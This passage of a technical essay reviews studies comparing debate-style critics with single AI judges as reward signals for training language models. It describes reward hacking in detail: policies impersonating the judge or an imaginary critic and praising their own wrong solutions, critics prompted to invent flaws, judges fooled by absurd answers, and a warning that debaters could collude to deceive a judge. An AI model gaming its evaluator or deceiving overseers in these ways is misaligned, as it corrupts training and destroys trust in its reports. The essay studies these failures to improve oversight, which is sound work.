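|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 8 | 1.000 | +0.375 | +1.41 |
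| 2 | 6 of 8 | 0.750 | +0.125 | +0.47 |
| 3 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | −0.250 | −0.94 |
| 4 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | −0.250 | −0.94 |

The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.265. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The second solution's reward of 0.75 is above the mean, so that solution becomes slightly more likely. If the other three had won all their votes, the same reward would have made it less likely. Chance also affects the rewards because each solution gets only one critique, so a wrong solution can beat a right one if its critique happens to miss the error.

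### One model in both roles

To train both roles, the procedure picks one turn of the debate at random for each problem. It samples any earlier turns once and holds them fixed, samples several versions of the chosen turn, and then samples every later turn once for each version. Only the chosen turn contributes to the update. Kenton and colleagues call this "prefix-then-diverge".

Choosing the solution produces a group like the one in the table, while choosing the critique produces several critiques of one solution. Suppose that solution is wrong, and the judge accepts it in 6, 6, 4 and 0 of 8 verdicts after four different critiques. The critiques earn 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and their advantages in the GRPO-style calculation are −0.82, −0.82, 0 and +1.63. Training strongly reinforces the last critique, which led the judge to reject the solution every time. The two rewards add up to 1 instead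 of 0, but this does no harm because the calculation compares critiques only with other critiques and solutions only with other solutions.

Sharing weights saves memory, but learning one role can interfere with the other. When Zou and colleagues trained two models to discuss pairs of responses, separate weights helped far more than shared ones. Kenton and colleagues do not report that comparison for their debate. They cut the learning rate to a quarter of its single-judge value to keep training stable. Since only about half of each batch trains solutions, the generator changes much less per step than in the single-judge runs.

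### Measuring whether the judge can still tell right from wrong

Mean reward rises when the solutions get better, and it also rises when the policy gets better at fooling the judge. To separate the two, Kenton and colleagues treat the judge as a classifier and compare its verdicts with the answer key. Let $a$ be the number of right answers that the judge accepts and $b$ the number of right answers that it rejects, and let $c$ and $d$ be the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. The judge MCC combines the four counts:

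$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+c)(a+b)(c+d)(b+d)}}$$

The invented figures below show how reward and MCC can move in opposite directions. They cover 100 answers at two stages of training, with one verdict each.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60 | 62 |
| Right answers rejected | 10 | 3 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 6 | 25 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 24 | 10 |
| Mean reward | 0.66 | 0.87 |
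| Generator's accuracy | 70% | 65% |
| Judge MCC | 0.64 | 0.34 |

For the late stage, the numerator is $62 \times 10 - 3 \times 25 = 545$, the denominator is $\sqrt{87 \times 65 \times 35 \times 13} \approx 1604$, and the ratio is 0.34. Someone watching only the reward would see steady progress, even though the generator had got worse and the judge had started to accept most of its mistakes.

The share of correct verdicts also falls, from 84 to 72 per cent, but it is a less informative measure. In the late stage, a judge that accepted every answer would still be right 65 per cent of the time. Its MCC would be 0 by convention, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

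Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in judge MCC during training. But MCC also depends on how many answers are right, so it can fall just because the policy has improved. A judge that always accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones has an MCC of 0.70 when half the answers are right and 0.56 when nine in ten are. Between 65 and 77 per cent accuracy, roughly the range in this study, the effect would lower that judge's MCC by only about 0.03, so a large fall in MCC together with falling accuracy needs another explanation.

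### Accuracy with and without the critic

With single-judge feedback, the reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked early and then declined along with judge MCC. With debate, the reward rose less, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through training and stayed there. The table shows the peaks on the validation problems.

| Training | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval | Runs |
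|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.6% | 71.7% | 3 |
| Debate | 74.7% | 73.7% | 4 |
| RLVR | 77.3% | 75.9% | 1 |

Kenton and colleagues summarise the benefit as the performance gap recovered, the part of the distance between the single judge and RLVR that debate covers:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

The share of the gap that debate recovered is a ratio of two small differences, so small errors in the peaks can change it considerably. If the true peak for RLVR were at the lower end of its interval and the other two were unchanged, debate would have recovered 66 per cent of the gap. If only debate's peak were at the lower end of its interval, the figure would be 23 per cent. RLVR had only one run, so its interval does not include variation between runs.

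Debate's peak is probably higher than the single judge's, but this is less certain than the paper's probability of 99.87 per cent implies. The calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the probability too high, because answers to an easy problem tend to be right together. Each group also pools runs that differ somewhat. The four debate runs use three word limits and one alternative prompt, although they behaved similarly.

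The height of the accuracy peak matters less than whether the policy stays near it. The study imitates a situation in which a developer has no answer key and sees only a reward that keeps rising after accuracy has begun to fall. Such a developer would stop at the single judge's peak of 72.6 per cent only by luck. With debate, the developer could stop halfway through the run or near the end and get about the same accuracy. The practical advantage of debate is therefore larger than 2 points, and it grows the longer the single-judge run continues past its peak.

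Some of this stability could come from the lower learning rate, because a generator that changes less per step takes longer to learn to fool the judge. A single-judge run at the same lower rate would test this. The learning rate probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Slower training should stretch the rise and the decline alike, but accuracy with debate stayed level for longer than it had taken to climb, whereas accuracy with the single judge peaked early and then declined.

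### How the policy fooled the single judge

In the single-judge runs, the generator learned to write in an authoritative tone, take mathematical shortcuts and declare problems flawed. It also inserted comments in the voice of the judge or of a nonexistent critic. About 90 per cent of its responses contained this impersonation by 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 per cent of the way through. Meanwhile, the judge's visible replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, often repeating the generator's steps without checking them.

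A printed transcript shows the whole pattern. The generator had to solve a problem in which a boss puts nine letters, numbered in order, on top of a secretary's pile one at a time during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 is done, and the task is to count the orders in which the remaining letters could be typed. The generator reasoned that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch and that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, which gives $2^7 = 128$ possibilities.

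But letter 9 need not come first. It may arrive at any point in the afternoon, or the secretary may already have typed it before lunch. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+1$ places for letter 9 and one further case without it, so the correct count is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704.$$

After reaching 128, the generator did not look for such cases. It wrote an imaginary review of its own solution in which the critic, called Bob in the prompts, "can't find flaws" and the judge finds the logic good. It then wrote that its reasoning was "exceptionally legible (done) and robust (done)". Those two adjectives come from the prompt, which lists what the generator needs to be rewarded and mentions an opponent even though the single-judge runs have none. A plainer prompt might have prevented the imaginary review, but probably not the habit of persuading instead of checking.

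The judge accepted the answer, but its explanation described letter 9 as typed last, which contradicts the solution it was approving. A one-line objection that letter 9 might already be done would have directed it to the mistake.

In a transcript from the debate runs, the critic raised that kind of objection. The problem asked for the smallest product of two expressions in $x$, $y$ and $z$ that add up to 8. The generator assumed that one expression could be as small as 3.62 and got a product of about 15.86, close enough to the correct 15.97 to be mistaken for it. The critic pointed out that no positive $x$, $y$ and $z$ produce the value 3.62. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed and rejected the answer. Late in these runs, the generator still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not impersonate anyone.

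Wrong answers that slip past a judge have the most influence on hard problems. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give the reason for GRPO. If a group has eight responses, each reward is 0 or 1, and the judge accepts a share $q$ of them, an accepted response has the advantage

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

An accepted response gets 0.54 when the judge accepts six of the eight, but 2.47 when it is the only one accepted. On a hard problem, the only accepted response may well be a wrong one that fooled the judge, and training then reinforces the trick more than four times as strongly as an ordinary success on an easier problem.

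Lyu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters against seven judges, some of which could be tricked with absurd answers. One judge accepted a single opening brace as correct on 63 per cent of problems. They calculated each trick's "exposure" by multiplying how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where a trick took hold, all of them on hard problems, the trick with the highest exposure did so first. The starting policy almost never produced the tricks by itself, so Lyu and colleagues first planted them by fine-tuning. Their results are therefore evidence about which trick a policy exploits first, but not about how often hacking happens without such fine-tuning.

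A critic could delay hacking by reducing exposure. Suppose a trick appears in 2 per cent of the 256 responses in each training step. If the judge accepts it 60 per cent of the time, it earns about three rewards per step. If critiques lower the acceptance rate to 10 per cent, it earns about one reward every two steps. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, no trick that started below about two rewards per step took hold within 300 steps. Nobody has measured exposure in a debate, so this explanation of the DeepMind result remains a hypothesis.

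Single-judge hacking also appears without planted tricks. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained policies with GRPO on GSM8K's grade-school math problems, using a judge that saw each solution but no reference answer. The table shows results for a half-billion-parameter policy and three Qwen2.5 judges.

| Judge's parameters | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at the start | Accuracy at step 150 |
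|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

A better judge prevented the loss of accuracy but did not produce a gain. This policy was too weak for a clean test, since training on the answer key didn't measurably improve it either. A larger policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained 5.4 points when trained on the answer key but did not reliably improve with any judge. Many of the errors the judges missed were ordinary ones. In one solution, the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41, an error a critic could point out in one sentence, yet the largest of the three judges scored the solution 0.82 out of 1.

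Testing on new problems does not protect against hacking if the test uses the same judge. In the DeepMind study, validation reward stayed much closer to training reward with a model judge than with RLVR. When Kenton and colleagues repeated the training on a fifth of the data, the gap widened a lot for RLVR but only a little for the single judge. They conclude that learning to convince a judge transfers to new problems more easily than learning mathematics. Their intuition is that a judge may have the same blind spots on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a trick learned on a few vulnerable problems could spread to all the others.

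### A weaker judge and a third turn

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems on its own. They also tried adding a third turn, in which the generator reads the critique and replies. This rebuttal gets the same reward as the solution, because both depend on the judge's verdict on the original answer.

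With the handicapped judge, debate with a rebuttal gave the most stable judge MCC and the highest validation accuracy, followed by debate with only a critique and then the single judge. Debate with a rebuttal nearly matched the accuracy reached with the standard judge and only a critique. For the standard judge, preliminary runs showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

In one transcript with the handicapped judge, the generator correctly solved $x^y = y^x$ with $y = \tfrac{3}{4}x$. The critic named no error but urged the judge to examine the calculus closely. The generator replied that its derivative was standard and explained its purpose, and the judge accepted the solution. Without a reply, a judge that can't do the calculus has little basis for dismissing the critic's suspicion. Many other rebuttals relied on capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics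 in these debates.

With the handicapped judge and a rebuttal, MCC started lower than with the standard judge and a critique, but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level. This makes sense because a judge that errs at random weakens the signal and slows learning, but doesn't favour any particular bad habit. A declining MCC suggests that the policy has learned to cause errors in the judge's verdicts.

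The third turn also slows the training of the first, because with three turns to choose from, only a third of the problems train the solution, compared with half in the two-turn debate. The order of the three methods therefore matches how slowly each one trains the generator's first answer. The figures do not separate this effect from the value of the reply.

Kenton and colleagues state that hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. Their results with a handicapped judge don't show whether this gap or simply the judge's quality matters, because the handicap changes both. Wang tried to separate the two and found more support for quality. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy fooled a 3-billion judge about 3.5 times sooner than a 1.5-billion policy fooled a 7-billion judge, even though the 3-billion judge was larger relative to its policy. But Wang tested only 12 combinations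 of policy and judge, too few to separate the explanations statistically, and the judge was smaller than the policy in only one of them. Still, a developer who can afford a better judge has reason to use it even if the current one already outperforms the policy.

### Prompts that tell the debaters to mislead

Kenton and colleagues told the generator to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer, to test whether the reward can overcome bad instructions. At first it complied, often clumsily. On one problem, it found no solution in its calculations but still answered 1024. Sometimes it wrote in its visible solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer.

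Accuracy started much lower in these runs but rose to about the same peak as with the normal prompt. Late in training, the generator was ignoring the instruction and solving the problems. According to the paper, this happened because solving a problem correctly is an easier way to win than defending a false answer. Debate kept its advantage over the single judge whether the runs used the standard judge or the handicapped one.

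One critic had instructions to mislead the judge by defending wrong solutions and inventing flaws in right ones. With the handicapped judge, it kept inventing flaws throughout training, and the judge often accepted them. The likely reason is that the reward favours attacking a solution whether it is right or wrong. This conflicts with the prompt only when the solution is wrong, so nothing in training discourages the critic from inventing flaws in right solutions. Judge MCC was worse as a result, although the generator's accuracy rose about as much as with the normal critic.

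Training on the reward overrode honest instructions as well as dishonest ones. The default prompt describes the critic as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions, while an alternative instructs it to give the strongest evidence against the solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end with either prompt, because it gets no reward when a concession leads to eight votes for the generator. Even if a debater's persona is carefully written, training is likely to gradually remove the parts that the reward does not support.

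This is a mild test of misalignment, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A model that learned to mislead during earlier training may not stop as easily as one that was only instructed to mislead.

### Helping a single judge without a critic

Two simpler remedies without a critic both did worse than the ordinary single judge. In one, the judge compared two solutions from the policy, and the one it chose got a reward of 1 while the other got 0. The policy hacked this judge faster because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, even though seeing a correct solution beside a wrong one might have helped it detect the mistake.

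The format makes this worse because if both solutions are wrong, one of them still receives the full reward, whereas a judge of single solutions can reject both. Constitutional AI also asks its judge to choose between two responses, so the failure is relevant beyond mathematics, but the experiment was preliminary. Unlike a critique, a second solution comes with no account of where the first went wrong, so the judge has to find the discrepancy itself.

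The other remedy required the generator to write its solution in short numbered steps that the judge could check one by one. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then declined faster. Kenton and colleagues speculate that keeping to the format left the generator less capacity for the mathematics. Splitting the solution into steps would not have helped with the letters problem, since each step there followed from an unstated false assumption.

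Adding a critic wasn't enough either. Preliminary debates did no better than the single judge when they allowed a draw or used a critic that was not being trained.

### Teaching the critic to persuade the judge of the truth

The critic's reward stopped improving fairly early in the main runs, possibly because the critic could not tell right solutions from wrong ones. To test this, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic separately, with the answer key, on solutions from a fixed generator.

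One version rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do this reasonably well. The other rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, by supporting right solutions and refuting wrong ones, and this reward rose only slowly. The two rewards measure different tasks, so their values aren't comparable, but the results suggest that the critic has more trouble conveying to the judge whether a solution is correct than working it out.

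The paper suggests that the judge may be too noisy or too stubborn. Either would slow learning because of how advantages are calculated. If the judge gives a wrong solution all eight votes whatever the critic writes, every critique in the group earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that problem. If the votes vary by chance, some of the reinforcement goes to critiques that were just lucky.

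This limits what debate can achieve with a given judge. The generator improves because a critic can expose its errors, but if the best objection does not change the judge's verdict, the error still earns a reward. This may be one reason debate levelled off below RLVR, though Kenton and colleagues say they cannot yet explain the plateau.

### Where the result applies

The study covers only mathematics problems with short final answers, where an objection is either sound or not and a capable judge can often check it. On questions of taste or values, a plausible objection may be as convincing as a correct one, and there may be no fact to settle the matter. Kenton and colleagues consider transfer to such tasks the most important open question.

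Scoring only the final answer also distorts the judge's job. A critic may find a real error in the reasoning even though the answer is right, in which case the generator should win under the rules. To apply them properly, the judge would have to solve the problem itself. In the transcript about the smallest product, the judge never found the correct value and ruled against the generator because a crucial step was wrong. That verdict was right, but it would have been wrong if the flawed step had led to the right number. Rewarding sound reasoning would make the judge's task easier and bring the experiment closer to the original idea of debate, in which a judge only has to follow one disputed step.

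The judge and the policy also come from the same model family and have similar training, unlike a human and the much more capable system they would supervise. The method also assumes that each debater is trying to win. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues warn that models that are already somewhat misaligned could cooperate to deceive the judge, and they rely on starting from a model that does not do this.

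Finally, neither debater has an identity persona, so the results support having a critic argue against an answer but are not evidence for giving debaters identities. In the design for medical advice, they support including the critic who looks for the most harmful error, to the extent that medicine resembles mathematics. They do not show whether a pharmacist, a general practitioner and a patient would write better criteria than one model with no persona.

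## Deciding between a debate and a single AI judge

A debate needs at least one extra response for every answer it labels, so it is only worth running if its labels are better than a single judge's. The training results so far favour debate by modest margins. RLDF beat single-judge RLAIF by 3 to 5 points on BBQ, and DeepMind's debates raised peak accuracy by about 2 points and kept accuracy from falling afterwards. To predict whether debate would help on another task, a developer needs experiments in which the same judge labels the same answers with and without a critic.

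### The same answers with and without a critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, ran this experiment on 976 programming problems and on the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A strong model answered each problem, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Hidden tests or the official solution then showed whether the judge was right. The judge saw one of four things:

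- the answer alone, which is single-judge feedback
- the answer and the generator's defence of it, with no critic (a format called consultancy)
- the answer and the critic's opening statement
- the answer and a full debate, in which both sides speak for two rounds

The critic was the same strong model in a second role. It read the answer and said whether it agreed, so it was free to endorse a correct answer. Elasky and colleagues trained none of the models, so their results concern the quality of the labels, not what a policy would learn from them.

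They measured that quality with macro-F1, which treats right and wrong answers as two classes and averages the judge's score on each. The score for one class is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the answers that the judge correctly puts in the class, $FP$ those it wrongly puts there, and $FN$ those it wrongly leaves out. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of each class correctly. Its $F_1$ is 0.83 for right answers and 0.76 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.79. A judge that accepts everything would have an accuracy of 60 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

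The table gives the change in macro-F1 in points, or hundredths.

| Generator and critic | Judge | Task | Critic's opening, compared with the answer alone | Full debate, compared with a one-sided defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +18.5 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +17.7 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +14.0 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | −1.6 | +1.4 |
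| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | +2.3 | −0.2 |

The critic helped a lot in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two, though a benefit smaller than about 3 to 5 points could have gone undetected there. Nearly all of the benefit came from the opening statement. Verdicts after the opening and after the full debate agreed in 94 to 99 per cent of cases.

In the three successful pairings, the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers was 7 to 10 percentage points lower after a debate than after a one-sided defence. Accepting fewer wrong answers helps training more than accepting more right ones, because training reinforces a wrong answer that the judge accepts, while a right answer that it rejects only loses its reward. Opus 4.5, by contrast, was too strict when it judged the answer alone, and the critic's opening raised its acceptance of right answers by 33 percentage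 points.

Elasky and colleagues found that the success of a pairing matched how much better the critic classifies answers than the judge does alone. Among the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 percentage points better in the smaller Qwen pairing. The gap in problem-solving ability didn't match success. Qwen3.5-122B solves 8.5 points more of the programming problems than its judge and helps it, while Qwen3.5-35B solves 13.2 points more than its judge and doesn't help.

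The judge also has to check what the critic claims. In the transcripts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67 per cent of its correct verdicts when it saw only the answers, but in only 16 per cent once it had read a critic's opening. Instead, it mostly summarised what the critic had written. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 61 to 25 per cent. In the successful pairings, the judges still did their own checking in at least 91 per cent of cases when a critic was present. In each of the five pairings, both conditions held or both failed, so we can't tell which matters more.

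### A critic no better than the judge

A hypothetical example shows why the critic's margin matters. A judge working alone classifies 80 of 100 answers correctly. A critic classifies the same answers and makes mistakes independently of the judge.

| | Critic correct on 80 | Critic correct on 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 64 | 72 |
| Only the judge correct | 16 | 8 |
| Only the critic correct | 16 | 18 |
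| Both mistaken | 4 | 2 |
| **Correct verdicts if the judge ignores the critic** | 80 | 80 |
| **If it guesses whenever they disagree** | 80 | 85 |
| **If it always follows the critic** | 80 | 90 |

The judge and the weaker critic disagree on 32 answers, and each is right on 16 of them. The judge therefore ends up with 80 correct verdicts whatever rule it uses for deferring to the critic. In practice the two may disagree even less often, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. If the critic is wrong on the same 20 answers as the judge, they never disagree.

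The example leaves out the critic's argument. If the judge can check that argument and settle 24 of the 32 disagreements correctly, it reaches 88 correct verdicts with a critic no more accurate than itself. So the condition Elasky and colleagues propose is a good rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. It should hold best for judges like gpt-oss-20B, which stop checking when a critic is present.

Given the last row, the successful pairings may not have needed a weaker judge. In those pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after reading the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own. If the judge mostly ends up with the critic's labels, a developer could skip a step by using the stronger model as the judge, which is often the right choice when a strong model is available and the developer trusts it. A weaker judge makes sense when the strong model is being trained. A critic rewarded for rejections,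 as in the DeepMind study, has an incentive to call every answer wrong, so its verdict can't be used as a label and a separate judge has to assess its arguments.

### Improving the judge first

Elasky and colleagues judged the Qwen3.5-122B code answers again with a larger judge and with a simpler prompt. The original prompt included four instructions that the simpler one dropped: treat the generator's defence as biased, trace an example, require a concrete failing input, and accept the answer if in doubt. The table shows macro-F1.

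| What the judge sees | 35B judge | 35B, simpler prompt | 122B judge | 122B, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.788 |
| Answer and one-sided defence | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Answer and critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |

Without a critic, deleting instructions from the prompt improved the small judge's performance by 8.5 points, nearly half of the 18.5 points the critic had appeared to add. Using a larger judge with the original prompt improved performance by 14 points. Neither change helped much when the judge already had a critic, so the critic's benefit fell to 4.6 points with the larger judge and the original prompt.

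The critic and the judge are the same model for those last 4.6 points, so the points may come from the critic's argument or just from a second reading of the answer under a different prompt. Averaging two independent verdicts on the answer alone would separate these explanations with roughly the same amount of compute. Elasky and colleagues instead tried a second generator that wrote and defended its own answer. It made no significant difference with the 35-billion-parameter judge and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points with the 4-billion-parameter one.

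A developer should therefore try several judge prompts before paying for a critic, and then a better judge if one is affordable.

### When the judge cannot read the evidence

All of these judges could see everything they needed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) instead tested a judge with limited access to the evidence. Two copies of the small model Llama3-8B read a short story and defended different answers to a multiple-choice question about it, one correct and one plausible but wrong. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, saw only the passages the debaters quoted. The models are old, but the comparison of formats is unusually careful.

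To train the debaters, Arnesen and colleagues had a debater write two speeches at each of its turns and continued the debate from both. The judge's average confidence in that debater's side at the end became the reward for the speech. Ordinary DPO would record only which speech did better. Their version also uses the size of the difference and trains the debater to prefer speech 1 with probability

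$$P = \sigma\big(7(r_1 - r_2)\big).$$

The procedure does not require reference answers. If the two speeches lead to confidences of 0.7 and 0.6, the target is 67 per cent, so a narrow win has less influence than a decisive one.

After this training, the same fixed judge was 4 percentage points more accurate than it was with debaters that had only learned to imitate earlier transcripts. Arnesen and colleagues gave one-sided advocates equivalent training. The judge then sided with the advocates in 50 per cent of cases, up from 36, but became no more accurate. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The advocates became repetitive, and 98 per cent of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first.

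Most of debate's advantage over a single advocate comes from showing the judge a case for each answer. Averaged over training, the judge was right 68 per cent of the time after hearing one advocate. Accuracy was 72 per cent when an advocate for each answer was scored separately and the scores were combined, and 75 per cent when the judge read both advocates side by side. In a debate, where each side also reads and answers the other, it was 77 per cent. Seven of the 9 points therefore came without either side seeing the other's case. The last 2 may not come from rebuttal either, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the advocates had not. Debates with one turn were as accurate as debates with two.

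This result should carry over best to tasks where the judge can't read everything, such as judging summaries of long documents or the work of an agent that ran for hours. In these tasks, each side can point the judge to the passages that matter. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier experiments on the same kind of reading questions, debate's advantage was smaller when the judge could see the text.

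### A direct comparison in creative writing

Few studies train one policy on labels from a debate and another on labels from a single judge. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this for Chinese greetings, such as messages for the Spring Festival or a friend's new car. Both policies started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and were trained with GRPO.

In the debate, one debater listed a greeting's strengths and another its weaknesses, with well-received greetings as examples. A judge weighed the two lists, and a reviewer checked the judge's reasoning. The debates produced 7,896 preference pairs for a reward model. The single judge scored each greeting 0 or 1 directly. Wei and colleagues had refined its prompt by having another model write poor greetings that were hard to recognise as poor. Whenever the judge disagreed with a reference label, a third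 model diagnosed the error and suggested an improvement to the prompt.

Human evaluators then rated the greetings. The table gives the percentage they found acceptable.

| Training | Popular occasions | Other occasions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 53.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.0 | 86.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then debate-built reward model | 94.6 | 91.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then single judge | 93.0 | 90.2 |
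| Single judge without fine-tuning | 95.0 | 92.4 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the single judge is superior, because the last row has the highest scores. But when both policies start from the same fine-tuned model, the debate's reward model is slightly ahead. Neither lead is convincing. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, so each probably comes from about 500 greetings. At that sample size, a gap of 1.6 points has a margin of error of about 3 points. The clearer difference is that training on the debate's reward model failed to converge without fine-tuning first, while the single judge worked from the start.

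The debate produced somewhat better labels. On 2,000 greetings, half of them popular with users and half not, it matched the popularity labels 87.6 per cent of the time, compared with 85.5 per cent for the single judge. The published precision and recall imply that the single judge accepted about 267 of the 1,000 unpopular greetings and the debate only about 127, although the debate also rejected more of the popular ones. Halving these false acceptances made no clear difference to the trained policy. Some of the benefit may have been lost in the reward model, or a roughly correct signal may be enough to teach a small model to write greetings.

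The comparison also doesn't fully separate debate from no debate, since the reference labels for tuning the single judge could come from human annotators or from the debate's own preference data. When Wei and colleagues removed the debater that finds weaknesses, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and when they removed the debater that finds strengths, it fell to 54. This shows that a judge who reads only one side is badly misled, as with the one-sided advocates in the reading experiment. It doesn't show that the judge needs a debate at all, which they could have tested only by removing both debaters.

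### Whether the critic needs training

Debate is much simpler if an ordinary prompted model can serve as the critic, because then only the generator needs training. The evidence conflicts on whether a prompted model can fill that role.

Kenton and colleagues found that preliminary debates with frozen critics did no better than the single judge, and they conclude that training the critic along with the generator is essential. They report this result in one sentence without figures, so it is hard to know how thoroughly they tested the idea.

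Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached nearly the opposite result in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). The study simulates training by selecting among the model's outputs, without changing any weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker judge scores every solution-critique pair. Choosing the highest-scoring of several solutions simulates training the generator, and choosing the critique that most lowers a solution's score simulates training the critic. The study measures success by how often the selected solution is correct.

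On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score but lowered accuracy, a small-scale version of reward hacking. Adding a prompted critic reversed the decline. Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference to average accuracy on programming problems, grid puzzles or formal proofs.

In an invented example, the judge gives a wrong solution 0.9 and a right one 0.8, so it prefers the wrong one. Three critiques of each solution lower the wrong one's score to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and the right one's to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The averages are 0.53 and 0.63, so averaging over an ordinary critic's critiques already puts the right solution ahead. Using only the strongest critique of each gives 0.1 and 0.6, which widens the gap but selects the same solution.

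Arcadia's unoptimised critic also has an advantage over a frozen critic in real training, because its score for each solution is an average over all 50 critiques. DeepMind's generator got one critique per solution, and a single critique from the example would have missed the serious flaw two times out of three. A follow-up analysis posted with the study supports this explanation. Averaging over a larger number of ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the strongest helped very little in most settings.

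Selection also applies much less pressure than reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of 20 responses can make any response at most 20 times as likely, so a trick that appears once in 1,000 solutions can rise to at most 2 per cent. In DeepMind's single-judge runs, impersonating the judge or a critic rose to nearly 100 per cent. Adding a frozen critic in effect makes the judge somewhat better but leaves it fixed, and a generator that trains against that critic for long enough may learn which errors it misses. Arcadia's method could not detect this. The two results are therefore compatible if a prompted critic is good enough at first and training it matters later.

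Kenton and colleagues matched generators and critics from slightly different stages of training against each other. Later critics did better against the same generator during roughly the first quarter of training, but did not consistently improve after that. It would be useful to freeze the critic at that point and keep training the generator, to see whether the critic has to adapt throughout or just needs some initial practice.

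Arcadia calls its evidence on training the critic inconclusive. The main experiment used only 28 questions, and the debaters could not reason privately before writing. Stronger critiques did help on five of the ten programming problems, usually because they contained a numerical counterexample. One of these counterexamples is less impressive than the study suggests. The problem asks how many steps a random walk takes on average to visit every point of a star-shaped tree, and the solution's formula gives 6 for a tree with two arms of length one. The winning critique calculated 4 and declared the formula wrong, and the judge then gave the solution no chance of being correct. The true answer is 5, because the walk reaches one end in one step and then needs four more on average to reach the other. The critic was right that the formula fails on this tree, but the judge accepted its incorrect calculation.

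The two labelling studies also found different effects from rebuttals. Rebuttals did not help in the study by Elasky and colleagues, but in Arcadia's study they raised accuracy on programming and grid puzzles and lowered it on proofs. The prompts may explain part of this difference. Arcadia's critic is forbidden to concede, so it attacks even correct solutions, which may then need a defence, while the critic in the other study can agree with the solution.

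### Choosing a signal

The comparisons suggest measuring three accuracies before training, on a sample of answers with known labels: the judge's alone, the critic's, and the judge's after reading the critic. The sample can't be very small. With nearly 1,000 problems, Elasky and colleagues could detect differences of 3 to 5 points, but with 100 the smallest detectable difference would be roughly 10 to 14 points.

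Two of the recommendations in the table below draw on studies that trained policies with both debate and single-judge rewards. The recommendation to train a critic is based on training in mathematics, and the advice on taste is based on training only on greetings. The advice on hidden evidence assumes that a result about judges' accuracy also applies to training.

| Task | Judge alone | Critic | Budget | Recommended signal |
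|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program can check the answers | Any | Not needed | Any | The program's result (RLVR) |
| Objections can be checked, as in code or mathematics | Misses many errors, but checks the critic's claims | Classifies answers clearly better than the judge | Enough to train both roles | Judge's verdict after one critique, with a trained critic |
| Same | Same | Same | Enough for extra critiques, but not for training a critic | Verdicts averaged over several prompted critiques, in a short run |
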